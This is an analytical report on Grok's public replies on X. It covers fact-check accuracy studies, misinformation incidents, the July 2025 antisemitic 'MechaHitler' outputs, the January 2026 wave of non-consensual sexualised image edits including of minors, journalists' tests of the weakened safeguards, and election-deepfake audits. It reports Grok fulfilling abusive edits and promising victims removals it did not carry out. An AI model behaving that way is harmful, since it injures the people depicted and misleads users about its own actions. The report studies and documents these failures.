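A chatbot that cannot search is useless for breaking news, and human corrections on X are slow. The network's Community Notes are short corrections written by volunteers, and X displays one only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the first note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Someone had already called on Grok for 85.7 percent of the posts that eventually got a note.

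Grok also covers far more posts than notes do. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a 10 percent sample of requests from January and February 2026 that used common phrases for asking whether something was true. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in the main analysis, 3.3 percent displayed a note, or about one for every thirty answers Grok had given.

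Community Notes also cannot confirm that a post is accurate, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the questioned posts to be true. If those verdicts are roughly right, many people who turn to Grok need confirmation that something, such as an evacuation order, is real, which Community Notes volunteers cannot give them.

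Good sources also help. Grok's answers about the German elections were mostly accurate and relied heavily on news media, according to the Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate*. Reporters had covered those elections for weeks, but in the first hour after an explosion, a search may return little except rumours.

### When the posts are false

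X gave Grok the job of summarising breaking news in April 2024, replacing a team of human editors. On 4 April, many verified accounts posted that Iran had attacked Israel, and Grok turned the story into a headline and a description. Iran did not attack until nine days later. The same month, Grok took jokes about a solar eclipse literally and produced the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". In both cases, it seems to have treated many similar posts as evidence, although people repeating a rumour or a joke add no new information.

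After Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, Grok also falsely told users that the Democratic Party could not replace him because the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Several secretaries of state, who oversee elections in most American states, wrote to the company to ask for a change. In August, the company altered Grok to direct people to the federal government's voting website whenever a question contained election-related terms.

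A list of trigger words is a crude filter, but it suited this problem because someone whose harmless election question set it off received a link to a reliable source instead of a refusal. The false answers had a limited audience at first, because only paying subscribers could use Grok and it did not yet reply in public threads. Now that it does, the same mistake could appear under a candidate's own post.

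Mistakes about individuals can do more immediate damage. After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok named an innocent Canadian man as the killer, repeating a claim from an account that impersonated a television station. The man deleted his social media account because of the harassment that followed.

Chatbots without a reply account make such errors too. In June 2025, Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X both confirmed a false story that Chinese cargo planes had taken military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 leading chatbots on it, and six repeated it as fact. Chatbots can pick up the same falsehoods through web search, but on X the falsehoods arrive faster and the chatbots' public replies spread them.

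### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to the @grok account. The update restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In that time Grok praised Adolf Hitler, criticised Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then temporarily disabled the account.

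In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI wrote that the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the instruction led Grok to copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering. On this account, Grok could produce hateful replies even if the underlying model had no extremist leanings, and it published them without anyone checking them.

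That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. xAI had recently told Grok to be "politically incorrect", removed that instruction after the antisemitic posts, and restored it a week later. The company also blamed a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison noticed that this line was missing from xAI's published history of Grok's instructions, so outsiders could not check when xAI had added it.

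Posts about the incident remained online after the code was fixed. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and when users asked for its surname, it searched the internet because it had none. It found the viral joke and gave its name as "MechaHitler", according to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the instructions again to require independent analysis.

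The surname error shows how a chatbot on a social network can base new answers on its own mistakes. Grok's replies became news and jokes, people posted about them, and Grok drew on those posts in its next answers. A developer could reduce the problem by excluding the chatbot's own posts from its searches, but quotations and screenshots of them would remain.

### How accurate is Grok as a fact-checker?

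In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks on X. They compared the answers on a small sample of posts with the ratings of professional fact-checkers, and a later version of the study used a larger sample. Wack and Warren instead asked a Perplexity model to assess posts on which Grok had already given a verdict.

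| Comparison | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and fact-checkers, early version | 100 posts | 54.5% |
| Fact-checkers with each other, early version | 100 posts | 64.0% |
| Grok and a fact-checker, later version | 188 posts | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers with each other, later version | 188 posts | 59.3% |
| Grok's and Perplexity's replies on X | Posts that both rated | 52.6% |
| Perplexity with Grok's "true" verdicts | 177 requests | 84.2% |
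| Perplexity with Grok's "false" verdicts | 178 requests | 79.8% |

Grok's agreement rate was 57.9 percent, and the professionals agreed with one another only slightly more often. Many of the disagreements therefore probably concerned posts that were partly true or hard to classify, so the remaining 42.1 percent is not Grok's error rate. Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other outright, with one calling a post true and the other false, on 13.6 percent of the posts that both rated. The higher figures in the last two rows leave out posts that Perplexity could not resolve, and two AI systems can also make the same mistake.

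These results support using Grok for a rough assessment of many posts, but not relying on it alone to judge a single post. Indicator, a publication about online deception, similarly advises against trusting it on fast-moving news and pictures of conflict. Readers often cannot check Grok's replies, since only 30.4 percent of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. Grok's wrong answers may also persuade people.

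Only about 5 percent of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample concerned whether a picture or video was authentic, so these averages are weak evidence about images. The evidence on images is less favourable. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025. One AI-generated video, which showed a destroyed airport supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the replies wrongly said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within a minute, and other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

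Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to call the video fake, although some later replies still treated the footage as real. The improvement fits research by Stanford University and other institutions on 15 language models and more than 6,000 political claims, described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

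If Grok depends on human corrections, it matters whether it discourages people from writing them. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests for notes, new notes, ratings and the number of contributors all fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok joined X. This does not prove that Grok caused the fall. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no less likely to receive a helpful note, but comparing posts with one another could miss a decline in volunteering across the network.

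### Full Fact's tests of AI-made pictures

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims it was about to debunk. Reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question, then asked it again after publishing their article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

In 14 of the 33 earlier errors, a chatbot accepted a faked or edited picture or video as genuine, and Grok made 13 of those errors. It accepted an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a photograph of a real arson attack on a Jewish charity. Most of the models asked also accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight. One Gemini model made the opposite mistake and dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. This kind of error could be just as harmful if the footage were evidence of a crime.

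Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate or rank the chatbots fairly. It chose claims that were already misleading people, which are harder than average. Its reporters also used the models through services for developers. Google objected that these models were outdated and said that the website version of Gemini consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that some questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. These are reasonable objections to conclusions about the consumer apps. But using developer services may have made Grok's results look better, since Renault and colleagues found that its developer versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than its account on X did.

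A published correction makes a correct answer more likely, but people who asked earlier have already received a wrong one. After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself. Grok also corrected its answer about the ambulances, citing Full Fact's work. But two Gemini models kept accepting a fake picture of the Earth from space as real, and Grok corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

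### What a check on one request misses

If 300 strangers each ask Grok to add a clown's nose to the same woman's graduation photograph, and all 300 pictures appear beneath her post, she is plainly the target of a pile-on. Yet no single picture breaks a rule against sexual, violent or deceptive images, so an output filter that checks each picture separately would accept them all.

When many people make requests, a filter is also more likely to let through a picture that the policy does forbid. If 300 people each request a forbidden edit and the filter independently misses 1 percent of such requests, the chance that at least one picture gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Suspending accounts after several blocked attempts would not help, because each person needs to try only once. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8 percent of users had called on Grok only once. A sample will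 miss some repeat use, but many accounts probably have too little history to reveal a pattern.

The audience matters as well. Two friends might enjoy the clown picture in a private chat, but under a public post it could reach the woman's employer. Most of Grok's replies have few readers. Half of those that Bobek and colleagues studied had 44 views or fewer, though even an audience that small could include a whole school class.

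Unlike a filter that checks a single request, X can tell which post Grok is replying to, how many people have asked for edits of the same picture, and whether one user keeps requesting images of the same person. Preventing these failures therefore calls for controls on where and how often Grok publishes, as well as better classifiers.

### Controls on publication

The simplest change would be to stop people from editing pictures in other people's posts unless the poster has allowed it. After the abuse of January 2026, X added an option to its iPhone app that can block changes by Grok. Neither X nor xAI announced it publicly, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. Social Media Today reports that users have to select the option when they upload a picture, so it doesn't protect people who don't know about it. The Verge's *X says you can block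 Grok from editing your photos* found that the option only stops others from tagging @Grok to request an edit, and that they can still edit the picture with Grok in other ways.

A better default would block edits to every picture unless its owner allowed them, as artists who enjoy remixes might. But the person who posts a photograph is often not the person in it. A newspaper may publish a picture of a crash victim, or a father may post one of his daughter's football team. X would therefore need a stricter rule for realistic edits of people, one that doesn't depend on the poster's permission. Such settings can keep an altered picture from appearing automatically beneath the original, but they cannot stop someone from saving the original and altering it with another tool.

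Grok could address this last problem by sending the finished picture only to the person who asked for it, who could then post it under their own name. Some would still post it, but the extra step would discourage people acting on impulse and make it clear who had chosen to publish. Satirists would lose almost nothing. Making fact-checks private would be a greater loss because a public answer can help other readers, though few of them currently see it.

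X has relied more on limits on the person making the request. Before the paywall of January 2026, it set daily limits on free image generation, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A daily limit on each account can slow one persistent harasser, but 100 people with ten edits each can still make 1,000 pictures of the same woman. A limit on edits per photograph would stop them after the first few. Users could avoid it by using different photographs of her, and linking those would require face recognition, which creates its own privacy risks.

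X also blocked users from making pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such pictures are illegal, DW reported. A block based on the user's location is poorly suited to a public network, because the person depicted may live in a country with stricter laws.

For breaking news, X could delay Grok's answers about a new picture until a reliable source has examined it. The delay would matter little to many people, because half of the verification requests in Bobek and colleagues' data came more than six hours after the original post. But it would be dangerous if the picture showed a real flood approaching someone's house. Grok could instead reply immediately that nobody has confirmed the picture, and link to the emergency services. Grok has responded this cautiously before, when a rumour spread in June 2025 that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. DFRLab examined more than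 170 of its replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

X could use these requests to decide when Grok should be cautious. When many people suddenly ask whether the same picture is real, the picture is often misleading or newsworthy, and Indicator uses such requests to track viral posts. X could send these pictures to human reviewers first and have Grok give everyone the same cautious answer until the reviewers finish. A single answer would prevent the contradictions that DFRLab found, but a wrong one would mislead everyone who asked, so Grok should express confidence only when the evidence is strong.

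## Sexualised images of real people and the Grok case

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, and one post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account. 404 Media traced pictures of this kind to a Telegram group whose members used Designer, a free image tool from Microsoft. Microsoft could not reproduce the explicit pictures but tightened Designer's checks on prompts, and X briefly blocked searches for Swift's name. The abusers had needed separate companies' products to make and spread the pictures, but by the end of 2025 anyone could do both on X with a single reply to Grok.

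Grok had some limits at first. When a Fortune journalist asked several times for a nude picture of Taylor Swift in August 2024, Grok returned a clothed one each time. By August 2025, its "spicy" setting was producing topless videos of her.

### From the first reports to the mass requests

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, X users could start asking the @Grok account to generate images in March 2025, and about a month later they could ask it to edit existing ones. The first reports of users altering images of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie without their consent appeared that May. In July, xAI replaced its image generator, Aurora, with Grok Imagine, which kept faces closer to the original photograph.

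Requests multiplied after X added its edit button on 23 and 24 December. On 28 December, @Grok posted an apology for a picture of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. X Corp. told the commissioner that it began its crisis procedure that day and started working with xAI on the problem. The first technical restrictions came 11 days later.

Musk meanwhile drew more attention to the feature. Besides the picture of himself in a bikini, he shared one on 31 December that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. On 2 January he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the network's history. Conger and colleagues note that Bier did not mention the images.

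X Corp. and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who deliberately got round the safeguards. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, replies that users did not need to get round them, because Grok responded to simple, direct requests. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the organisation's first report on the case, found that "bikini" and "clothing" were among the most common words in requests for images.

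According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to show people from photographs in revealing clothes. Its filters may have been checking for the wrong thing. A nudity filter will pass a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, as it should, because most such pictures are harmless. The picture is abusive if it was made from a photograph of her in a coat and she never agreed to the change. To detect such an edit, a filter has to compare the finished picture with the upload, or analyse the upload and the instruction together. A filter that checks only the finished picture could stop the abuse only by blocking ordinary beach photographs as well.

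xAI had considered the danger before launch, but on too small a scale. Its privacy assessment mentioned photorealistic images made for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the risk from occasional sexualised fakes as low and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. Nor did xAI assess @Grok separately, since the account only gave people another way to use existing features. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok shows its pictures to everyone who can see the thread.

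### How many pictures

When the commissioner asked how many harmful fakes Grok had made, X Corp. said only that, by 6 March 2026, it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it could not reliably count the harmful fakes on Grok's own website and app. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X had also blocked research into sexualised AI images on its network.

Outsiders therefore relied on samples. Reuters counted public requests for ten minutes on 2 January. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes), analysed @Grok's pictures over 24 hours. Bloomberg reported her analysis in an article that The Star reprinted as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Indicator cites an early estimate by the detection company Copyleaks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published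 the largest estimate, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures.

| Who counted | Period | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Grok images it observed | Non-consensual sexualised images | About 1 a minute |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
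| Reuters | 10 minutes on 2 January | Public requests | Attempts to put women in bikinis | 102 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by @Grok | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

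The last three results are closer when expressed as hourly rates. Averaged over each period, the estimate by Conger and colleagues is about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's is about 11,400, compared with Oh's 6,700. The smaller counts measure different things. Reuters counted requests, whether or not Grok fulfilled them, and its result corresponds to about 600 an hour. Copyleaks covered only the images it observed on the day the surge began, and called its estimate conservative.

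Chance explains almost none of the gap between 41 and 65 percent. For a random sample of n images in which a share p is sexualised, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, this is 0.0066, or less than one percentage point.

The difference comes mainly from what each group counted. CCDH included anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. They used one model to find these images and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. Their article links to OpenAI's free moderation service, which suggests it was the second model. A classifier built to find sexual content would probably not flag some of the bikini pictures that CCDH counted.

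Oh's definition was also broad, yet her count of 6,700 an hour is the lowest of the three. She also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share applies to the same day, she saw about 7,900 images an hour in total. Conger and colleagues' figures imply an average of more than 20,000, so Oh may have captured only part of Grok's output and undercounted the sexualised images.

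None of these image counts measures how many people had not consented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH did not examine the requests behind the pictures, so its total includes some invented people and perhaps some users who wanted pictures of themselves. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin did read the requests in about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported. Applying that share to CCDH's three million would be a mistake, because the two samples covered different material.

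### The comparison with undressing websites

The Bloomberg article reports that the other top five undressing websites "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour", and it never calls this a combined total. Many accounts state that Grok made 84 times as many such images as the five websites combined, a figure that comes from dividing Oh's 6,700 an hour by 79. TechSpot added the word "combined" in its summary.

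The most natural reading is that each site produced an average of 79 an hour. The five together would then have produced 395, and Grok about 17 times as many. If 79 was the hourly average for the whole group, the figure of 84 times is correct. The article does not make clear which is meant, so it is safer to say that Grok produced at least 17 times as many as all five. Indicator also gave the hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which is 24 times too low.

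### Images of children

Bouchaud's best-known figure is that 2 percent of the images, about 400 of the 20,000, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes apparent 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud looked through those pictures and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some very young. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of likely children in its own sample of 20,000. The periods covered by the two samples overlap by only four days, and CCDH used a wider definition.

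CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000 sexualised images of children from the 101 in its sample. Because that count is small, with a usual margin of about 20 in either direction, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classifiers often misjudge age, which could widen the range further. Engadget reported that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January.

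Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, but this does not address most of the pictures Bouchaud found, which showed swimwear or transparent clothes. Wired reported on 7 January that AI Forensics had examined about 800 pieces of content made on Grok's own website and app, and that almost 10 percent appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. In a later sample, AI Forensics again found sexual content with people it suspected were minors, and reported it to the French authorities.

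### The people in the pictures

Public figures appeared in only 6 percent of the images Bouchaud studied. The women depicted had a median apparent age of 22.5, compared with 31.5 for the men, and 92 percent of the women seemed to be under 30. Among the requesters whose profile picture showed a face, 83 percent looked male. A model guessed age and sex from the pictures, so these figures are reliable only as a rough description of the whole group.

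The older market for sexual fakes concentrated on fewer people. The 43,000 videos on the forum Mr. Deepfakes showed only 3,800 people, about 11 videos each, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. By contrast, the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, many of whom had simply replied to a photograph. Of the replies that tagged Grok for any purpose, 97.5 percent were to someone else's post.

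Several women described the effects to Bloomberg. Maddie, a 23-year-old student who planned to study medicine, had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. On New Year's Day she found that a stranger had used Grok to remove him and put her in a bikini, and that a second stranger had made the picture more revealing. She said she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted", and asked for anonymity because she worried about her job prospects. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no reply. When she reported another post by one of the two men, X answered that it had found no violation of its rules. The images were still online when Bloomberg published its article.

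An influencer known as BBJess had been getting earlier fakes taken down from other websites, and they had begun to disappear when Grok users made new ones. The abuse got worse after she criticised it publicly. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, said some users treated her own pictures as permission to sexualise her in ways she had not agreed to. One user asked Grok to make her look like a cancer patient, knowing she had survived cancer. She posted a notice refusing consent and blocked Grok's account, but neither worked, and she could not leave X without losing work.

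Women also argued with Grok beneath the pictures. The Star reports that its replies often included an apology and a promise to remove them, but in many cases the images stayed up and Grok kept making new ones. A chatbot can write a convincing promise that it has no way to keep, and someone who believes it may not report the image to the platform.

Grok also produced such images of children and teenagers. Most of the young people Bouchaud identified were teenagers, nearly all girls, who had posted their own photographs with a harmless request to Grok. Men then replied with sexual or degrading requests, and Grok fulfilled them. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported that users had sexualised photographs of her, including one from her childhood, and later sued xAI.

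Some of the pictures humiliated people in ways that a filter for sexual content would only partly cover. Futurism (2026) reported that users put women, including a Jewish Holocaust survivor, in swastika bikinis. Indicator reported that Grok also put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an American immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis. AI Forensics cites the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab as another harm that narrow definitions of sexual imagery miss. A nudity classifier would not flag such a picture, however distressing it was to her.

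The Canadian commissioner concluded that sexualised fakes create a real risk of significant harm, including damage to reputation, lost employment, bullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). This is a judgement about this kind of image and does not measure what happened to the people Grok depicted. The women's accounts confirm distress and fear for their work, but a few interviews cannot show how common the lasting effects are.

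### The first paywall

On the night of 8 to 9 January, X stopped @Grok from making images for users who did not pay. According to AI Forensics, verified accounts requested 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those accounts had continued at the same rate, the restriction would have cut the number of images by 78 percent without any improvement to the filter. People without a subscription could still use the edit button and Grok's website and app.

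In Bouchaud's sample, around half of @Grok's images showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 percent. A paywall reduces the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce the sexualised share this much. The drop is consistent with xAI's statement to the commissioner that on 8 January it also began to block sexualised fakes of identifiable people through @Grok. Publicity may also have discouraged some users, or some may have lost interest.

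In March, X Corp. claimed that violations had fallen by about half, a smaller drop than AI Forensics reported. Both figures could be right if the company compared totals over a longer period.

### The ban on revealing edits

X announced on 14 January that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, anywhere in the world, including for paying users. xAI told the commissioner that it extended the same protection that day to Grok's website, its app and the private chatbot inside X. Journalists soon tested those products and found that the protection often failed.

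The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, with invented stories about colleagues, friends or strangers who had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts.

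The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10). Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it did not comply. In other cases it returned nothing, gave a general error message or drew a different, apparently invented person.

A filter usually cannot tell whether someone consented, but in this test the reporters had warned Grok that the person had not. A chat model that took the warning into account could have refused without examining the photograph. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, so the results do not measure how Grok handled those requests.

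CBS News repeated the exercise on 26 January with a reporter who had agreed to appear in the pictures. Both the free Grok app and the Grok tool for verified users on X produced images of the reporter in a transparent bikini, according to its article *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026). Grok replied that it did not know who the person was and therefore treated the edit as fiction. A sensible rule would treat an unknown person in an uploaded photograph as real, because that person is more likely to be a private individual than an invented one.

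CBS established that such edits were still possible, but one reporter's pictures cannot give a failure rate. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that Grok refused Euronews' request for a sexual image on 20 January and said xAI had blocked such pictures. The day before, however, AI Forensics had looked at 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. These conversations show that sexual pictures remained available, but not how common such pictures were among all Grok's users, because AI Forensics does not explain how it selected the sample.

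The new checks may also have focused on women, who had been the main targets. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that the safeguards blocked some of the more obvious requests but let others through. In the Reuters test, Grok sexualised a photograph of a male colleague after the reporter described him as shy, and continued when told he had been abused as a child. A developer can easily miss such a gap if it tests a repaired filter only on the cases that caused the scandal.

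xAI did not explain the failures. It answered questions from Reuters, CBS and Euronews with the same message: "Legacy media lies."

### Location blocks and the second paywall

The location block on generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing came with the worldwide ban, but X did not name the places the block covered. CBS tested the app from a device in Britain, then made the device appear to be in Belgium and in the United States, and the app complied each time. This did not fully test the location block, because CBS edited a photograph instead of asking for a picture from a description. But the app did not appear to apply a stricter filter to users in Britain than to users elsewhere.

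By 19 March, xAI had limited Grok Imagine on its website and app to paying subscribers. According to the commissioner's report, this second paywall was also partial, since non-paying users could still make a limited number of images in the chat section.

In June, Wired examined hundreds of public links to content on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised fakes of real women, including a politician. Some were photorealistic, and some had appeared on X only days earlier, IBTimes UK reported. Wired could not tell how many of the fakes were made after the paywall, because Grok hides the dates of its images. Grok also keeps images private unless users share them, so public links show only some of what users make. The links disappeared after Wired asked about them.

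In the same investigation, researchers told Wired that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and of forums for sexual fakes complained that Grok had become stricter. Their complaints are useful evidence because people who want forbidden pictures have no reason to exaggerate how well the filter works. But Henry Ajder, who has studied sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, judged that Grok still fell short of the standard of other mainstream tools.

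### How rival chatbots answered the same requests

Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every prompt, usually with a warning about consent. When Bloomberg tested ChatGPT in early January, the chatbot replied that it could not edit photographs of real people to put them in sexualised clothing.

These refusals show that xAI's competitors already had filters that could stop what Grok was doing, but not that those filters were close to perfect. Even if Reuters tried all 98 of its prompts on a chatbot and the chatbot refused every one, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. Reuters also stated bad intentions in the prompts, which made them easier to refuse than a request from someone who did not mention consent.

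Wired's comparison in June was less one-sided. Wired had found captivity scenes on Grok's website in which a giant man holds a celebrity in his fist, and it submitted similar prompts to other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini rejected one request but drew a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand for another, and Google declined to comment. An image of a hand holding a tiny woman could come from a children's film, so a filter that looks for nudity or particular words is unlikely to flag it. The prompts describe a real woman's captivity as a sexual fantasy, and detecting that requires a check that can interpret the scene and recognise the woman as a real person.

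Rivals' stricter rule can also block legitimate requests. A swimwear shop that wants to show its new range on a model who has signed a contract may be refused, just as Maddie's harassers would be. The shop can instead photograph the model in the swimsuit or use a specialised service that verifies her consent. Maddie had no comparable way to protect herself, since reporting the pictures did not get them removed.

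## Fake political and news images, and labelling as an alternative to refusal

Instead of refusing to make a political picture, a provider can make it and label it as AI-made, because a fake photograph of something like election fraud does most of its damage when people believe it. A label doesn't prevent the harm from a fake nude, which hurts the woman in it even if everyone who sees it knows that AI made it. Whether labelling is good enough for political pictures depends on how much harm the fakes do and on whether the label reaches the people who see them.

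### Audits of election images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* describes an early audit conducted during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Researchers wrote 40 prompts about the election and ran each one on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of the 160 runs. Midjourney did so in 65 percent of its runs, so the other three must have averaged about 33 percent. All the tools except DreamStudio had specific policies on election disinformation but still produced misleading pictures of voters and ballots.

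Images of election fraud are harder to filter than images of candidates, which a filter can block by checking for a name or a face. A picture of someone putting several envelopes into a ballot drop box may show a crime or a man legally returning his family's votes, depending on the caption and the state's laws.

Later that year, NewsGuard asked three image generators to illustrate 20 false news stories. Grok illustrated 16, Midjourney nine and OpenAI's DALL·E two. OpenAI was still trying to block images of all public figures.

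By October 2025 several companies had relaxed such rules. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. Grok drew all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT drew about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. OpenAI's video app Sora showed only people who had opted in. Gemini had been among the strictest in the Tow Center's testing, but after Google released a new image model in October, Gemini drew realistic images of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and several others.

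Attending a protest is legal and usually harmless, so this test measured what the companies permit rather than how well their filters work. Grok and Meta AI both tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor, but neither produced a good likeness. This unplanned protection for lesser-known politicians will not last long, since models improve and users can upload photographs.

Two months later, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) reported in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that Google's Nano Banana Pro had illustrated all 30 false claims they tried about politicians, public health and well-known brands.

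The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six generators in spring 2026 and again that October. In the spring, every one of them made convincing fakes, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. One was a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and another showed an invented raid on an event for registering voters. The October results differed by company:

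| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons instead of realistic fakes |
| Gemini | Fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes with no visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Little change |

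Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, conclude that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that Gemini's pictures still carried an invisible watermark.

A tool fails this kind of test if it makes a single convincing fake, so the six tools, which all failed, could have very different failure rates. Chatbots also vary from one attempt to the next, so one request that Meta AI refused in April and fulfilled in October is weak evidence that Meta loosened its checks. The evidence that ChatGPT changed is stronger because it drew cartoons consistently.

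But ChatGPT may have improved only on voting and fraud, the subjects the Brennan Center concentrated on. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. If both results are right, OpenAI's safeguards are now weaker for images about candidates than for images about voting, the reverse of 2024.

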